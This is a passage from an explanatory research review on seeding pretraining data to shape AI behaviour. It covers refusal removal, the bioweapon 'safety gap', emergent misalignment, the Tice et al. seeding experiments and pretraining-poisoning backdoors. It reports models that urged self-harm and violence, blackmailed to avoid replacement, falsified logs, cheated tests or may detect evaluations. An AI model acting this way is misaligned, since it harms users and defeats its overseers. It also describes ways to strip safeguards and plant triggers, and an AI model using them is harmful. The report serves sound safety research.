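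Further fine-tuning can also bring refusals back by accident. Halloran took the models with the direction erased and fine-tuned them on 243,000 examples of ordinary instructions and answers, and all of them regained some refusals. They also became less successful at writing jailbreaks, though the paper gives the average fall as 37.5 per cent in one place and 45.3 per cent in another.

### The safety gap

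Refusals conceal more in a large model than in a small one. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The researchers, who work at the safety organisation FAR.AI, estimate this capability as

accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on biology relevant to weapons. Its questions are harmless enough that models seldom refuse them. Compliance is the share of questions the model answers from a set of 283 openly dangerous ones about biological weapons.

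Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 assistants with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They removed the safeguards either by fine-tuning the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by erasing the refusal direction, although they could not run the erasure on the largest model. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous questions, while the modified models complied with up to 95 per cent. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which was about 55 per cent for the smallest model and 85 per cent for the largest.

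Suppose compliance rises from 5 to 95 per cent in both those models. The gap is then 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.50 for the smallest and 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.77 for the largest. The gap grows with model size because the larger model learned more biology in pretraining, while its refusals are just as easy to remove. Qwen-2.5 models showed the same trend.

The estimate probably understates the growth. Guessing on a four-option exam gives 25 per cent, so guessing inflates the smallest model's score of 55 per cent. If scores are rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, the two accuracies become 40 and 80 per cent, and the larger model's gap is twice the smaller one's. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be too high in absolute terms, because a model that passes an exam may still give poor answers to dangerous open-ended questions.

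Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, and larger models lost less. Erasure had little effect on quality, which agrees with Halloran's results. An attacker who wants dangerous help therefore does best with an assistant that has lost only its refusals.

Neither study tested dispositions such as a willingness to deceive developers. Some informal evidence suggests that some trained behaviours are easier to remove than others. In an early 2026 experiment on Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese open-weight model, adding a fixed vector to the activations cut the share of English answers biased towards the Chinese government from about half to 7 per cent. The same kind of intervention worked much less well in Chinese and on refusals. One possible explanation is that the developer added the English bias late in training, while the Chinese bias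 also reflects the Chinese text used in pretraining. That would matter for seeding, because it implies that tendencies strongly reflected in the pretraining text are harder to remove. But this explanation is a guess. Also, most of the remaining 7 per cent were refusals to help with illegal acts against the Chinese government, which may not be political bias.

### A model that writes like a base model

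The best-known attempt to turn an assistant back into a base model came less than two weeks after OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published gpt-oss-20b-base, an altered version of the smaller model. VentureBeat (2025) reported that he had first tried and failed to get base-model text out of it with prompts. After a conversation with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, he tried a small low-rank update to the weights, reasoning that this might be enough to bring back the old behaviour if the weights still held most of what the model had learned in pretraining.

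Morris trained rank-16 LoRA matrices on one part of layers 7, 15 and 23. According to the model card for *gpt-oss-20b-base*, these had 60,162,048 trainable parameters, or 0.3 per cent of the model's 21 billion. Training used FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and ran for 1,500 steps of 16 sequences each. The total of 24,000 sequences is close to the roughly 20,000 documents that VentureBeat reported. Training took four days on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

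Morris's 24,000 sequences had a maximum length of 8,192 tokens, so they contained at most 197 million tokens, and probably far fewer because most web pages are short. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* system card, the pretraining data ran to trillions of tokens. Even one trillion would be over 5,000 times as much text as Morris used, so he can't have taught the model much about the world.

The altered model writes like a base model. When asked about the capital of France, it continues with more quiz questions, about the president of Peru and the largest country in Africa. When greeted, it produces a reader's comment on an article about cannabis in Florida. It also gives instructions for weapons and crimes, which the original model would refuse to give. In a short test, it reproduced passages from three of six books word for word.

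Critics soon objected that this was not a base model. Post-training teaches a model how the assistant character behaves, and also to treat every input as part of a conversation with that character. On this view, Morris's training removed only the second habit. Morris's own observations are good evidence that the assistant character is still there and appears when the input has the right format. When the input looks like a dialogue between a human and an assistant, the altered model sometimes answers as a polite chatbot. With the original chat format, it can still work through reasoning tasks, though somewhat less well.

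Another objection is that any competent language model trained on FineWeb will write more like FineWeb, whatever its original base model was like. FineWeb also differs from the mix of text OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, which emphasized science and programming and was filtered to remove hazardous material. Morris said that he had recovered the base model's distribution "with some error" and did not claim to have recovered its weights. The size of that error is unknown because OpenAI did not release the base checkpoint, which would be needed for comparison.

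The book passages are the best sign of real recovery, since the model is unlikely to have learned them from 20,000 web pages. They show that memorised text survived post-training, but not that the base model's dispositions did. A model that writes web comments is of little use to someone who has seeded text about how AI assistants behave, and when this model is made to act as an assistant again, much of the behaviour instilled by OpenAI's post-training seems to return.

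### An assistant with a harmful character

Fine-tuning can also make an assistant malicious on subjects the training examples didn't cover. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, on unrelated questions, the tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusals because a model that has only stopped refusing still gives harmless answers to harmless questions.

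Wang, Dupré la Tour and other OpenAI researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that insecure code was only one of many causes of broad misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and tested the resulting models on 44 prompts designed to draw out misaligned answers. Bad advice in any of the fields produced broad misalignment, while good advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice.

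Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded wrong answers. The model never saw a bad answer written by someone else. Some of the resulting models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features. They then compared each feature's average activity before and after the bad-advice training and selected the 1,000 that had increased most. They added or subtracted each of these features in the model's activations to see how the model's answers changed.

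Ten features had a strong influence, and the researchers named the strongest one the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the tuned models suppressed their misalignment. It was active in every misaligned model they examined.

The autoencoder learned this feature from pretraining text, so the harmful character probably draws on material that was in the model before any fine-tuning. But a base model can produce many characters, and the bad-advice training made one of them the default, so the result isn't a return to the base model.

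OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) reports that many of the features that had become less active relate to giving advice and answering questions. The feature whose activity fell most is strongly active at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Turning it back up brought the misalignment score below 1 per cent in every misaligned model, but turning it down in the original GPT-4o produced only limited misalignment. The old character is lost as the new one appears, but weakening the old one does not seem to be enough to produce the new one.

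### Erosion as a rival explanation

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment and brings back the base model's behaviour, rather than creating new behaviour. The paper compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the assistant, and the assistant after training on insecure code.

One test measured how likely each version was to write a given harmful answer, in which the model wishes it could kill people who are dangerous to it. The base model and the misaligned model gave the answer similar probabilities, and the assistant gave it a much lower one. This would be expected if the misaligned model had reverted to the base model, but also if it had learned to be malicious. A malicious model would favour harmful answers, and a base model could give them similar probabilities simply because it allows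 for almost any continuation.

The evidence that Giordani considers strongest comes from the activations. For each layer, the paper defines an alignment direction,

v = (mean activation of the assistant) − (mean activation of the base model),

calculated on the opening of each insecure-code answer. It then measures how far along v each model lies. In the early layers the misaligned model is close to the assistant, and in the deeper layers it moves towards the base model.

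A model's position along the line between the base model and the assistant doesn't show how far it has moved away from that line. Suppose the base model is at (0, 0), the assistant is at (1, 0), and fine-tuning moves the assistant to (0.4, 3). Along the line, the tuned model has gone 60 per cent of the way back to the base model, but it is about 3 units from both models, which are only 1 unit apart. The full distance to the base model would show whether this had happened.

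The activations also came from insecure code, which the misaligned model had been trained on. The three-way comparison does not include a model trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues found that such training does not cause misalignment, so if that model also moved towards the base along v, the movement could not explain the misalignment.

Giordani also compared the gradients from two datasets with identical insecure answers. In one, the user's request states an educational purpose, and training on that dataset doesn't cause broad misalignment. The gradients from the two datasets were often unrelated or opposed, which Giordani interprets as a sign that the model responds to the intent behind an answer. But the calculation first subtracted an average gradient. If that average covered both datasets together, the subtraction alone would make their gradients more opposed. Giordani does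 not treat this analysis as definitive proof of erosion.

Wang and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of the theory, that emergent misalignment is only the loss of safety training. They repeated the bad-advice training on a GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, without safety training. Under that theory, this model should have been broadly misaligned from the start. It scored 7 per cent for misalignment, because of bad answers in a few narrow areas, and became broadly misaligned only after the bad-advice training, to about the same degree as the ordinary version. Erosion of earlier training could still play a part, because this model had been trained as a helpful assistant and could lose that training. The quick repair of misaligned models, with 200 harmless examples in one case, is consistent with either account.

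### Telling reversion from new learning

The most obvious test is to compare the altered model with its base checkpoint on the same questions in the same format. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) did this for 32-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on narrow harmful data. It sampled 50 or 100 answers to each question and averaged the harmlessness scores.

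On 320 questions about harmful subjects, all seven misaligned models scored significantly differently from the base model. On 1,414 ordinary questions, three of five did. A full return to the base model would have left no such differences. Across questions, the misaligned models' scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the base model's, which therefore account for roughly 9 per cent of the variation. Even that may overstate the influence of pretraining, since some questions tend to produce bad answers from any model. A fair test would first control for the original assistant's scores.

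Another test is to vary the fine-tuning data. The resulting behaviour should vary with the data if the model is learning something new, but stay much the same if it is reverting to its pretrained dispositions. The broadest evidence comes from Domingues and colleagues, who fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often had very different scores on the individual behaviours, which favours new learning.

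The EMERGE benchmark addresses several sources of confusion in earlier work. It excludes test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data. For 12 of the 13 datasets, it includes a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no misalignment. It also tracks refusals, coherence and general ability. Tracking refusals matters because the benchmark scores a refusal as the right response for four of the eight behaviours, including dangerous content. A model that had merely stopped refusing would score worse on those four without having acquired a harmful character.

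EMERGE cannot show whether a model has moved towards its pretrained state, though. Domingues and colleagues use "base model" to mean the assistant before the narrow fine-tuning, so the scores are calculated without the pretrained checkpoint.

Training on harmless data can also cause misalignment. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on chemistry answers from Stack Exchange sites. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. A model wouldn't learn malice from good chemistry answers, so part of the effect may come from weakening the assistant's earlier training, as Giordani proposes.

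For seeding, the decisive test has to vary the pretraining data. Researchers would train two models that differ only in whether the corpus contained the planted text, then give both the same post-training and remove the safety training in the same way. Let S be how often the seeded model shows the planted behaviour, and U how often the unseeded one does. The amount that removal reveals is

R = (S_after − U_after) − (S_before − U_before).

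Suppose the rates are 5 and 3 per cent before removal and 40 and 15 per cent afterwards. Then R = 25 − 2 = 23 points, and safety training had been suppressing an effect of the planted text. If the rates afterwards are 40 and 38 per cent, R is zero, because removal has made both models worse by 35 points and the planted text did not contribute to the increase. R is also zero if the rates are 30 and 10 per cent both before and after, because the released model already showed the effect of the planted text.

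The method of removal also affects how the results can be interpreted. Fine-tuning on harmful examples might teach both models the planted behaviour, or teach them something else that hides it. Erasing the refusal direction involves no new training examples, so a planted disposition that appeared afterwards could only have come from earlier training. But erasure leaves the rest of the assistant's character in place, and if that character suppresses the disposition, removing refusals alone would not bring it out.

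## Seeded text about AI behaviour, and whether its effects return

Tice and colleagues ran the closest thing to a decisive test. They trained several models from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems in the training data, and gave every model the same post-training. They then fine-tuned the models further on harmless data to see whether the effects of the seeded text would return. The effects did not return, although an earlier version of the study had reported that they did.

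### Four models and 4,174 questions

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters. The four main versions differed as follows:

- The unseeded model learned from ordinary web text, including whatever people had written there about AI.
- The filtered model learned from the same text with most documents about AI taken out.
- The misalignment-seeded model learned from ordinary web text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems choose deceptive or power-seeking actions.
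- The alignment-seeded model learned from ordinary web text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems face the same choices and act as their developers would want.

The synthetic documents made up about 1 per cent of the tokens in both pretraining and midtraining. For the filtered model, a blocklist removed any document that named an AI company, an AI safety organisation or a fictional machine such as Skynet. It also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with a negative word like "dangerous". The blocklist flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text and 7.9 per cent of the midtraining text. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so the filter also caught documents such as a news report on a university discussion of the ethics of military AI.

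To measure dispositions, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. It based 2,671 of them on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 on a textbook. For each scenario in the first group, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind about an AI in a similar situation, in forms such as research papers, news stories and film summaries. No documents were written for the textbook scenarios, so these test whether an effect spreads beyond the situations in the seeded text.

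Each question appeared in four wordings and with the options in both orders. A model that guesses, or always picks the first option, will score 50 per cent.

### What the seeded text did to the base models

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. It also includes models that received the synthetic documents late, either only in midtraining or in a final extra billion tokens of training, half of them synthetic. The post-trained figures are for models with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant."

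| Synthetic text | Base model: article / textbook questions | Post-trained model: article / textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 / 39.6 | 41.0 / 38.8 |
| None, AI text filtered out | 30.9 / 21.7 | 31.4 / 25.7 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8 / 40.1 | 26.8 / 19.1 |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2 / 59.8 | 46.8 / 41.3 |
| Misaligned, final billion tokens | 73.5 / 67.9 | 47.5 / 42.6 |
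| Aligned, throughout | 9.2 / 5.9 | 12.4 / 9.6 |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0 / 4.3 | 20.2 / 19.9 |
| Aligned, final billion tokens | 0.9 / 0.6 | 14.4 / 13.5 |

Aligned documents had a much larger effect than misaligned ones. When the synthetic text was included throughout training, aligned documents lowered the rate at which the base model chose the misaligned option on article questions from 45 to 9 per cent, while misaligned documents raised it only to 51. On the textbook questions, the aligned documents worked almost as well, and the misaligned ones made no real difference. Guessing would also produce a rate of about 51 per cent, so that result is not evidence that the model preferred the misaligned option.

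One possible reason for the asymmetry is that the web already contains plenty of text about dangerous AI, so another 1 per cent adds little. Removing AI text lowered the rate to 31 per cent in the filtered model, which partly supports this explanation. But the unseeded model's rate could still have been higher. The same kind of misaligned documents raised the rate to 67 per cent when they appeared only in midtraining, and to 74 per cent when they came at the very end.

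Timing had a surprisingly large effect. The models given synthetic documents only in midtraining were trained on about 500 million synthetic tokens, compared with 5.5 billion for the models given them throughout, yet they differed more from the unseeded model. This makes it harder for an outsider to influence a model, because text planted on the web mostly ends up in general pretraining, where the misaligned documents had the least effect, and developers choose midtraining data more carefully.

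Tice and colleagues also tried fiction about aligned AI, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the characters a loyal AI companion, but it worked much less well than the documents about specific scenarios. They suggest this is because stories spend most of their words on plot and scenery, but also that the scenario documents may have done better mainly because they resembled the test questions. The seeded text had little effect on answers to general personality questionnaires, and post-training removed most of that effect.

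### What remained after post-training

Post-training moved most of the seeded models towards the middle of the range. The model that was given aligned documents last went from 1 to 14 per cent, so ordinary assistant training made it worse. The unseeded model barely changed, which fits the observation that the safety examples dealt with misuse rather than deception or power-seeking.

Aligned seeding still made a large difference. The model given aligned documents throughout made misaligned choices 12 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the unseeded model. But better conventional training might achieve much the same. OLMo 3, a model of similar size trained without these documents, made misaligned choices 14 per cent of the time on the same questions. Tice and colleagues had largely copied its post-training recipe, but OLMo 3 also had reinforcement learning and was the stronger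 model in general.

Surprisingly, the model that had received misaligned documents throughout made misaligned choices only 27 per cent of the time after post-training, 14 points below the unseeded model. On the textbook questions, its rate was 20 points below the unseeded model's. The rate had already dropped substantially before post-training, during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their set-up and no clear explanation.

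The misaligned documents may have helped by teaching the model to distinguish aligned from misaligned options. Each document also describes the aligned option and why the AI rejected it, and a model that has learned the distinction might be easier to train to choose the aligned option. The result could also be due to chance, because the researchers trained each model only once, and the margins of error cover variation across the eight versions of the prompt, not between training runs. The unseeded model also reused a checkpoint from an earlier project, while the misalignment-seeded model came from a new run with the data in a different order.

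The late-insertion models allow a cleaner comparison because they started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the unseeded model. In these models, the harm did last through post-training. Depending on the system prompt, the two misalignment-seeded versions made misaligned choices 6 to 11 percentage points more often than the unseeded model on article questions, and about 2 to 10 points more often on textbook questions. Before post-training, the gaps were 20 to 29 points. The post-trained models made misaligned choices just under 50 per cent of the time, so the lasting effect was a weaker preference for the aligned action rather than a clear preference for the misaligned one.

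A seeder could find this somewhat encouraging, but the effect was already visible in the finished model. Being able to remove safety training easily would make seeding more valuable only if the gap widened again when somebody fine-tuned the model.

### Harmless fine-tuning did not bring it back

Tice and colleagues tested this with 728 million tokens of further supervised training across 1.86 million conversations, nearly a fifth as much text as in the supervised stage of post-training. The data combined multiple-choice questions and Python programming, neither related to how AI systems behave. They measured the misalignment rate repeatedly during this training.

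Whatever their pretraining mix, the models generally kept the misalignment rate they had at the end of post-training. The misalignment-seeded model provides the clearest evidence, because post-training had cut its rate from 51 to 27 per cent and a return would have been easy to see. The unseeded model was less informative, because a full return would have moved its rate by only a few points. R, the previous section's measure of how much of the seeded text's effect appears only on removal, was about zero. Tice and colleagues report no sign of elasticity under these conditions.

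The test was mild, though, because the fine-tuning data was familiar. The multiple-choice questions were ones the models had already seen in midtraining, reformatted as conversations, and the programming data came from the same family of datasets as the original post-training. Fine-tuning does less damage when the data resembles what a model would write anyway, as Fraser and colleagues showed in experiments on refusals. Tice and colleagues also tracked only the models' answers to their scenarios and did not check whether the models had stopped refusing harmful requests, so the fine-tuning may have removed little or no safety training.

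If so, the experiment shows only that a business could train such a model on a lot of ordinary material without bringing back the effects of the seeded text. The argument also covers people who set out to remove the safety training and succeed, and the experiment does not show what would happen in that case.

### The earlier result

Tice and colleagues first published the study as a forum post on 20 December 2025, and the post's abstract reported the opposite. In that version, about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and Python training returned the unseeded and misalignment-seeded models to the misalignment rates of their base models, while the filtered and alignment-seeded models stayed aligned or improved. The post presented this as the first evidence of elasticity with realistic alignment data, and argued that good pretraining would protect a model even after its safety training had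 failed.

The study changed in several ways between the post and the 2026 paper.

| | December 2025 post | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 559,000 (about 1 billion tokens) | 14.9 million (about 11 billion tokens) |
| Stage at which the main models saw them | Midtraining only | Pretraining and midtraining |
| Corpus to which aligned documents were added | Filtered | Unfiltered |
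| Base models, article questions: unseeded / misaligned / aligned | 41% / 61% / 4% | 45% / 51% / 9% |
| Post-trained, no prompt about being an assistant: unseeded / misaligned / aligned | 46% / 60% / 35% | 35% / 27% / 13% |
| Harmless fine-tuning | About 120 million tokens, rates returned to base levels | 728 million tokens, no return |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. The December models were trained on the synthetic text only during midtraining, so they should be compared with the paper's midtraining-only models. In both versions, misaligned seeding raised the base model's rate, and part of the increase remained after post-training. The later design also fixed a problem with the first, in which the alignment-seeded model had both extra aligned documents and a filtered corpus, so it was impossible to tell which had helped.

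Tice and colleagues reversed their fine-tuning result in a footnote added after publication. They reported that a new test, with far more data and a slightly different mix, had come out negative. They were still investigating why the first test had produced such clear trends, but had come to believe that they had mostly been reading patterns into noise. They put the increase in data at about two orders of magnitude, but the totals they state differ by a factor of six, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

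The paper doesn't mention the earlier finding when it describes the fine-tuning test, but the abstract of the post still contains it. Anyone who cites the post as evidence that pretrained dispositions return is therefore citing a result that its authors have withdrawn. If a trend across several models and two system prompts could vanish with more data, then differences of a few points on the same measure between single training runs deserve little weight, including those that seem to show lasting harm from misaligned text.

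### Harmful fine-tuning made every version misaligned

In another experiment, Tice and colleagues used rank-32 LoRA to fine-tune their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Data like this can cause emergent misalignment. GPT-4o then graded the models' answers to general questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

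Aligned seeding didn't protect the models, though the researchers had hoped it would. All four became misaligned whichever of the three datasets they were trained on, and none did consistently better than the others. After training on the financial advice, the alignment-seeded model recommended absolute censorship as the fastest way to unify the world. The models also made far more misaligned choices on the scenario questions than they had before.

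Given this result, developers can't rely on well-behaved AI characters in the pretraining data to keep a model safe once somebody fine-tunes it on harmful examples. If post-training had been suppressing a planted disposition, the misalignment-seeded model should have ended up consistently worse than the others, but it did not. With training data this harmful, the fine-tuning seems to determine the outcome, and the seeded text had no effect that the test could detect.

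The experiment still doesn't quite test whether removing safety training brings back pretrained dispositions. Training on bad advice teaches a new habit, which could hide any remaining effect of the pretraining data. Nobody has yet taken matched models pretrained with and without the seeded text, removed only their refusals, and looked for the planted behaviour.

### A larger reasoning model with no safety training

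Tice and colleagues could not test reinforcement learning or complex tasks with models this small. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to test both with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering.

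None of the three received any safety training. OpenAI left it out so that it would not mask the effect of the documents, but this also makes them a useful test of the seeding argument. Removing a model's safety training should at most make it behave like a model that never had any. If safety training hides planted dispositions, they should have been visible in these three models.

As expected, the model trained on aligned documents did best of the three on the scenario questions, and the model trained on misaligned documents did worst. The gaps between the models were smaller than in the original study, and all three chose the aligned action much more often. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are a little further from the seeded text.

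The pattern did not hold in open-ended conversation. OpenAI ran seven tests, covering behaviours such as deception in realistic ChatGPT conversations and blackmailing someone to avoid being replaced. On five of them, the model trained on misaligned documents did about as well as the one trained on aligned documents. It did worse on blackmail but better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term welfare. Both models matched or beat the one trained without extra documents.

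The third group of tests had the models act as agents, and included programming tasks that could only be passed by cheating. The three models were indistinguishable on average across this group, but differed on individual tests. The model trained on aligned documents, for instance, did best at not falsifying logs and worst at verifying a long document.

OpenAI suggests that text about alignment failures, whether the AI in it behaves well or badly, may make the subject more salient to the model and so help it learn good conduct from later training. This would also explain the odd drop in the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on misaligned documents throughout, but it remains a guess. Alternatively, OpenAI says, the documents may make a model better at recognizing when it is being tested, in which case it would score well without behaving any better.

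This is the most discouraging evidence so far for anyone seeding text. Training on a concentrated set of documents about misaligned AI after pretraining, when it should be most effective, left no general tendency to misbehave in a model without safety training. The main reservation is that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or the fictional scenarios too narrow. Other kinds of documents, or text spread throughout pretraining, might have more effect.

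Pretraining text can affect how a model responds to attack when the developer controls enough of it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) appended moral reflections to 10 per cent of the documents from the start of training in models with 1.7 billion parameters. After the same supervised training as the baseline, these models gave way to attacks 1.7 per cent of the time on average, 63 per cent less often than the baseline. The share of the corpus involved was ten times what Tice and colleagues used, and the text again promoted good behaviour.

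### The quarantine token

Several of the same researchers now work at Geodesic Research, a non-profit organisation in Cambridge, England. In 2026 the group switched from full pretraining runs to midtraining because it worked well enough, let them start from much larger open-weight models, and was easier to adopt, according to AI companies they had spoken to. They now regard long reinforcement learning as a likely source of misalignment, and want to know how much a good starting point can protect a model from it.

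In theory, a model's starting point should matter because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already tries. Geodesic Research's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) examines this "rich-get-richer" dynamic, in which a slightly more common habit is rewarded more often and so becomes more common still. A small effect from pretraining text could grow in this way. In OpenAI's experiment, however, more reinforcement learning overwhelmed the effect of the documents on most tests.

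In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) asked whether seeded text can control what a model later learns from bad training data. They added a new token to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter open-weight base model from Nvidia, then trained the model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. The documents describe AI systems that behave well except in a "quarantine" mode, marked by the new token, in which they give dangerous advice, deceive people or assist malicious users. To limit forgetting, they mixed in an equal amount of text the model had already seen.

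After some ordinary conversation training, they fine-tuned the model on 18,447 examples of risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode. When they tested it without the token, it gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model that had the same prompts but none of the special documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the average rates were 17 and 41 per cent. Harmless features of the training data, such as answering in German, still carried over.

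Training a model on documents before post-training can change what it learns from later fine-tuning, even if the model is fairly large. Part of the drop in misalignment came from having a special mode, whatever the documents said about it. Misalignment still fell, though by less, when they described a mode in which the AI steers every conversation to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge.

The method also worked under reinforcement learning that rewarded dangerous advice. Misalignment rose almost to its maximum without any countermeasure, but stayed near zero outside quarantine mode in every run with the full set of quarantine documents. The protection weakened when the training also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, because the bad behaviour then became partly associated with the format. Adding similar instructions to the test questions brought back some of the bad behaviour.

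The results depended heavily on the amount of text and the model. Ten million tokens of documents had almost no effect, 300 million worked best, and 1.8 billion worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that with enough repetition the model learns the bad behaviour in the documents without the condition attached to it. With the same settings, the method did not work reliably in a 30-billion-parameter model. In a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced broad misalignment but not risky advice. Inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents, suppressed risky advice better and broad misalignment about equally well.

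The fine-tuned model also became more misaligned without the special token when the researchers told it in plain English that it was in quarantine, sandbox or simulation mode. "Quarantine" had the largest effect, raising risky advice to 51 per cent and broad misalignment to 37 per cent.

Those rates are close to the 49 and 41 per cent for the model that was not trained on the documents. The seeded text changed where the bad behaviour appeared but did not increase how much of it fine-tuning could produce. Before the risky-advice training, the model trained on the seeded text gave no risky advice under any of the four prompts and scored 2 per cent on the broader tests, despite having been trained on hundreds of millions of tokens about misbehaving AI.

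Kyle O'Brien, who worked on both this study and the 2026 paper by Tice and colleagues, has since written that he thinks text about misaligned AI really does make models misaligned, an effect called self-fulfilling misalignment. He is unsure whether it is the most important risk, and says more research is needed into whether it grows or shrinks in larger models.

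## Seeded triggers and false beliefs

A seeder can plant a false belief about one subject, or a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, without changing how the model behaves in general. Some of these beliefs and backdoors need far less text than the billions of tokens that Tice and colleagues used to shift dispositions, and some last through post-training. But that doesn't mean that removing the safety training makes them stronger, and for most of them there is little reason to expect it to.

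### Four planted behaviours

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Planted documents made up 0.1 per cent of the text, or 100 million tokens, and appeared at random points in training. Most were conversations between a user and an assistant, in the formats of five public models. The researchers used a different format in post-training, since a real attacker wouldn't know which one to copy. They post-trained the models with supervised training and then DPO, on public data for helpfulness and safety. They trained a separate set of models for each of the four attacks.

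The first attack made the assistant reply with random characters whenever the trigger appeared. A website owner might want this to stop AI products from using the site's pages. To detect gibberish, Zhang and colleagues used perplexity, which for a reply of T tokens is

exp[−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})].

The probabilities come from a second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A reply counted as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which means that this model gave the tokens a typical probability below 1 per cent. After post-training, the poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100 per cent of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, their replies were as fluent as those of clean models, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor.

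In the second attack, the trigger made the assistant repeat its whole prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. The score was the share of the prompt's tokens that the assistant repeated in the right order, taking the best of ten replies. This attack also lasted through post-training. With the trigger, the larger models revealed more of the prompt than clean models did when given a hand-written extraction request, but the smallest model revealed slightly less.

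The third attack planted beliefs and needed no trigger. It covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as which of two rivers is longer, and the planted answers to the factual ones were always wrong. For each comparison, the training text included 40 wordings of the question, and the test used ten others. After post-training, the poisoned models gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model told a user that Texas is slightly smaller than California. But the test compares only two prepared answers, so a model can favor the planted answer there and still never state the false claim unprompted.

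The fourth attack, a planted jailbreak, failed. Its documents paired harmful questions and a trigger with compliant answers, but after post-training the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones when the trigger appeared. The trigger still had some effect, often making replies incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5 per cent of the full corpus, may have been too weak to learn the pattern. They contrast the result with that of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who planted backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data and found that the backdoors survived safety training.

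Only the gibberish attack was tested with less text. It worked about as well at 0.01 per cent as at 0.1 per cent, and still clearly worked at 0.001 per cent, or 1 million tokens.

### Counting documents

If attackers always needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the training data, they would have to plant 10 billion tokens to attack a model trained on 10 trillion. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether attackers need a fixed percentage in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 100, 250 or 500 gibberish documents each. Larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the main runs.

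The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The extra clean text used to train larger models did not dilute the effect. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the other data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

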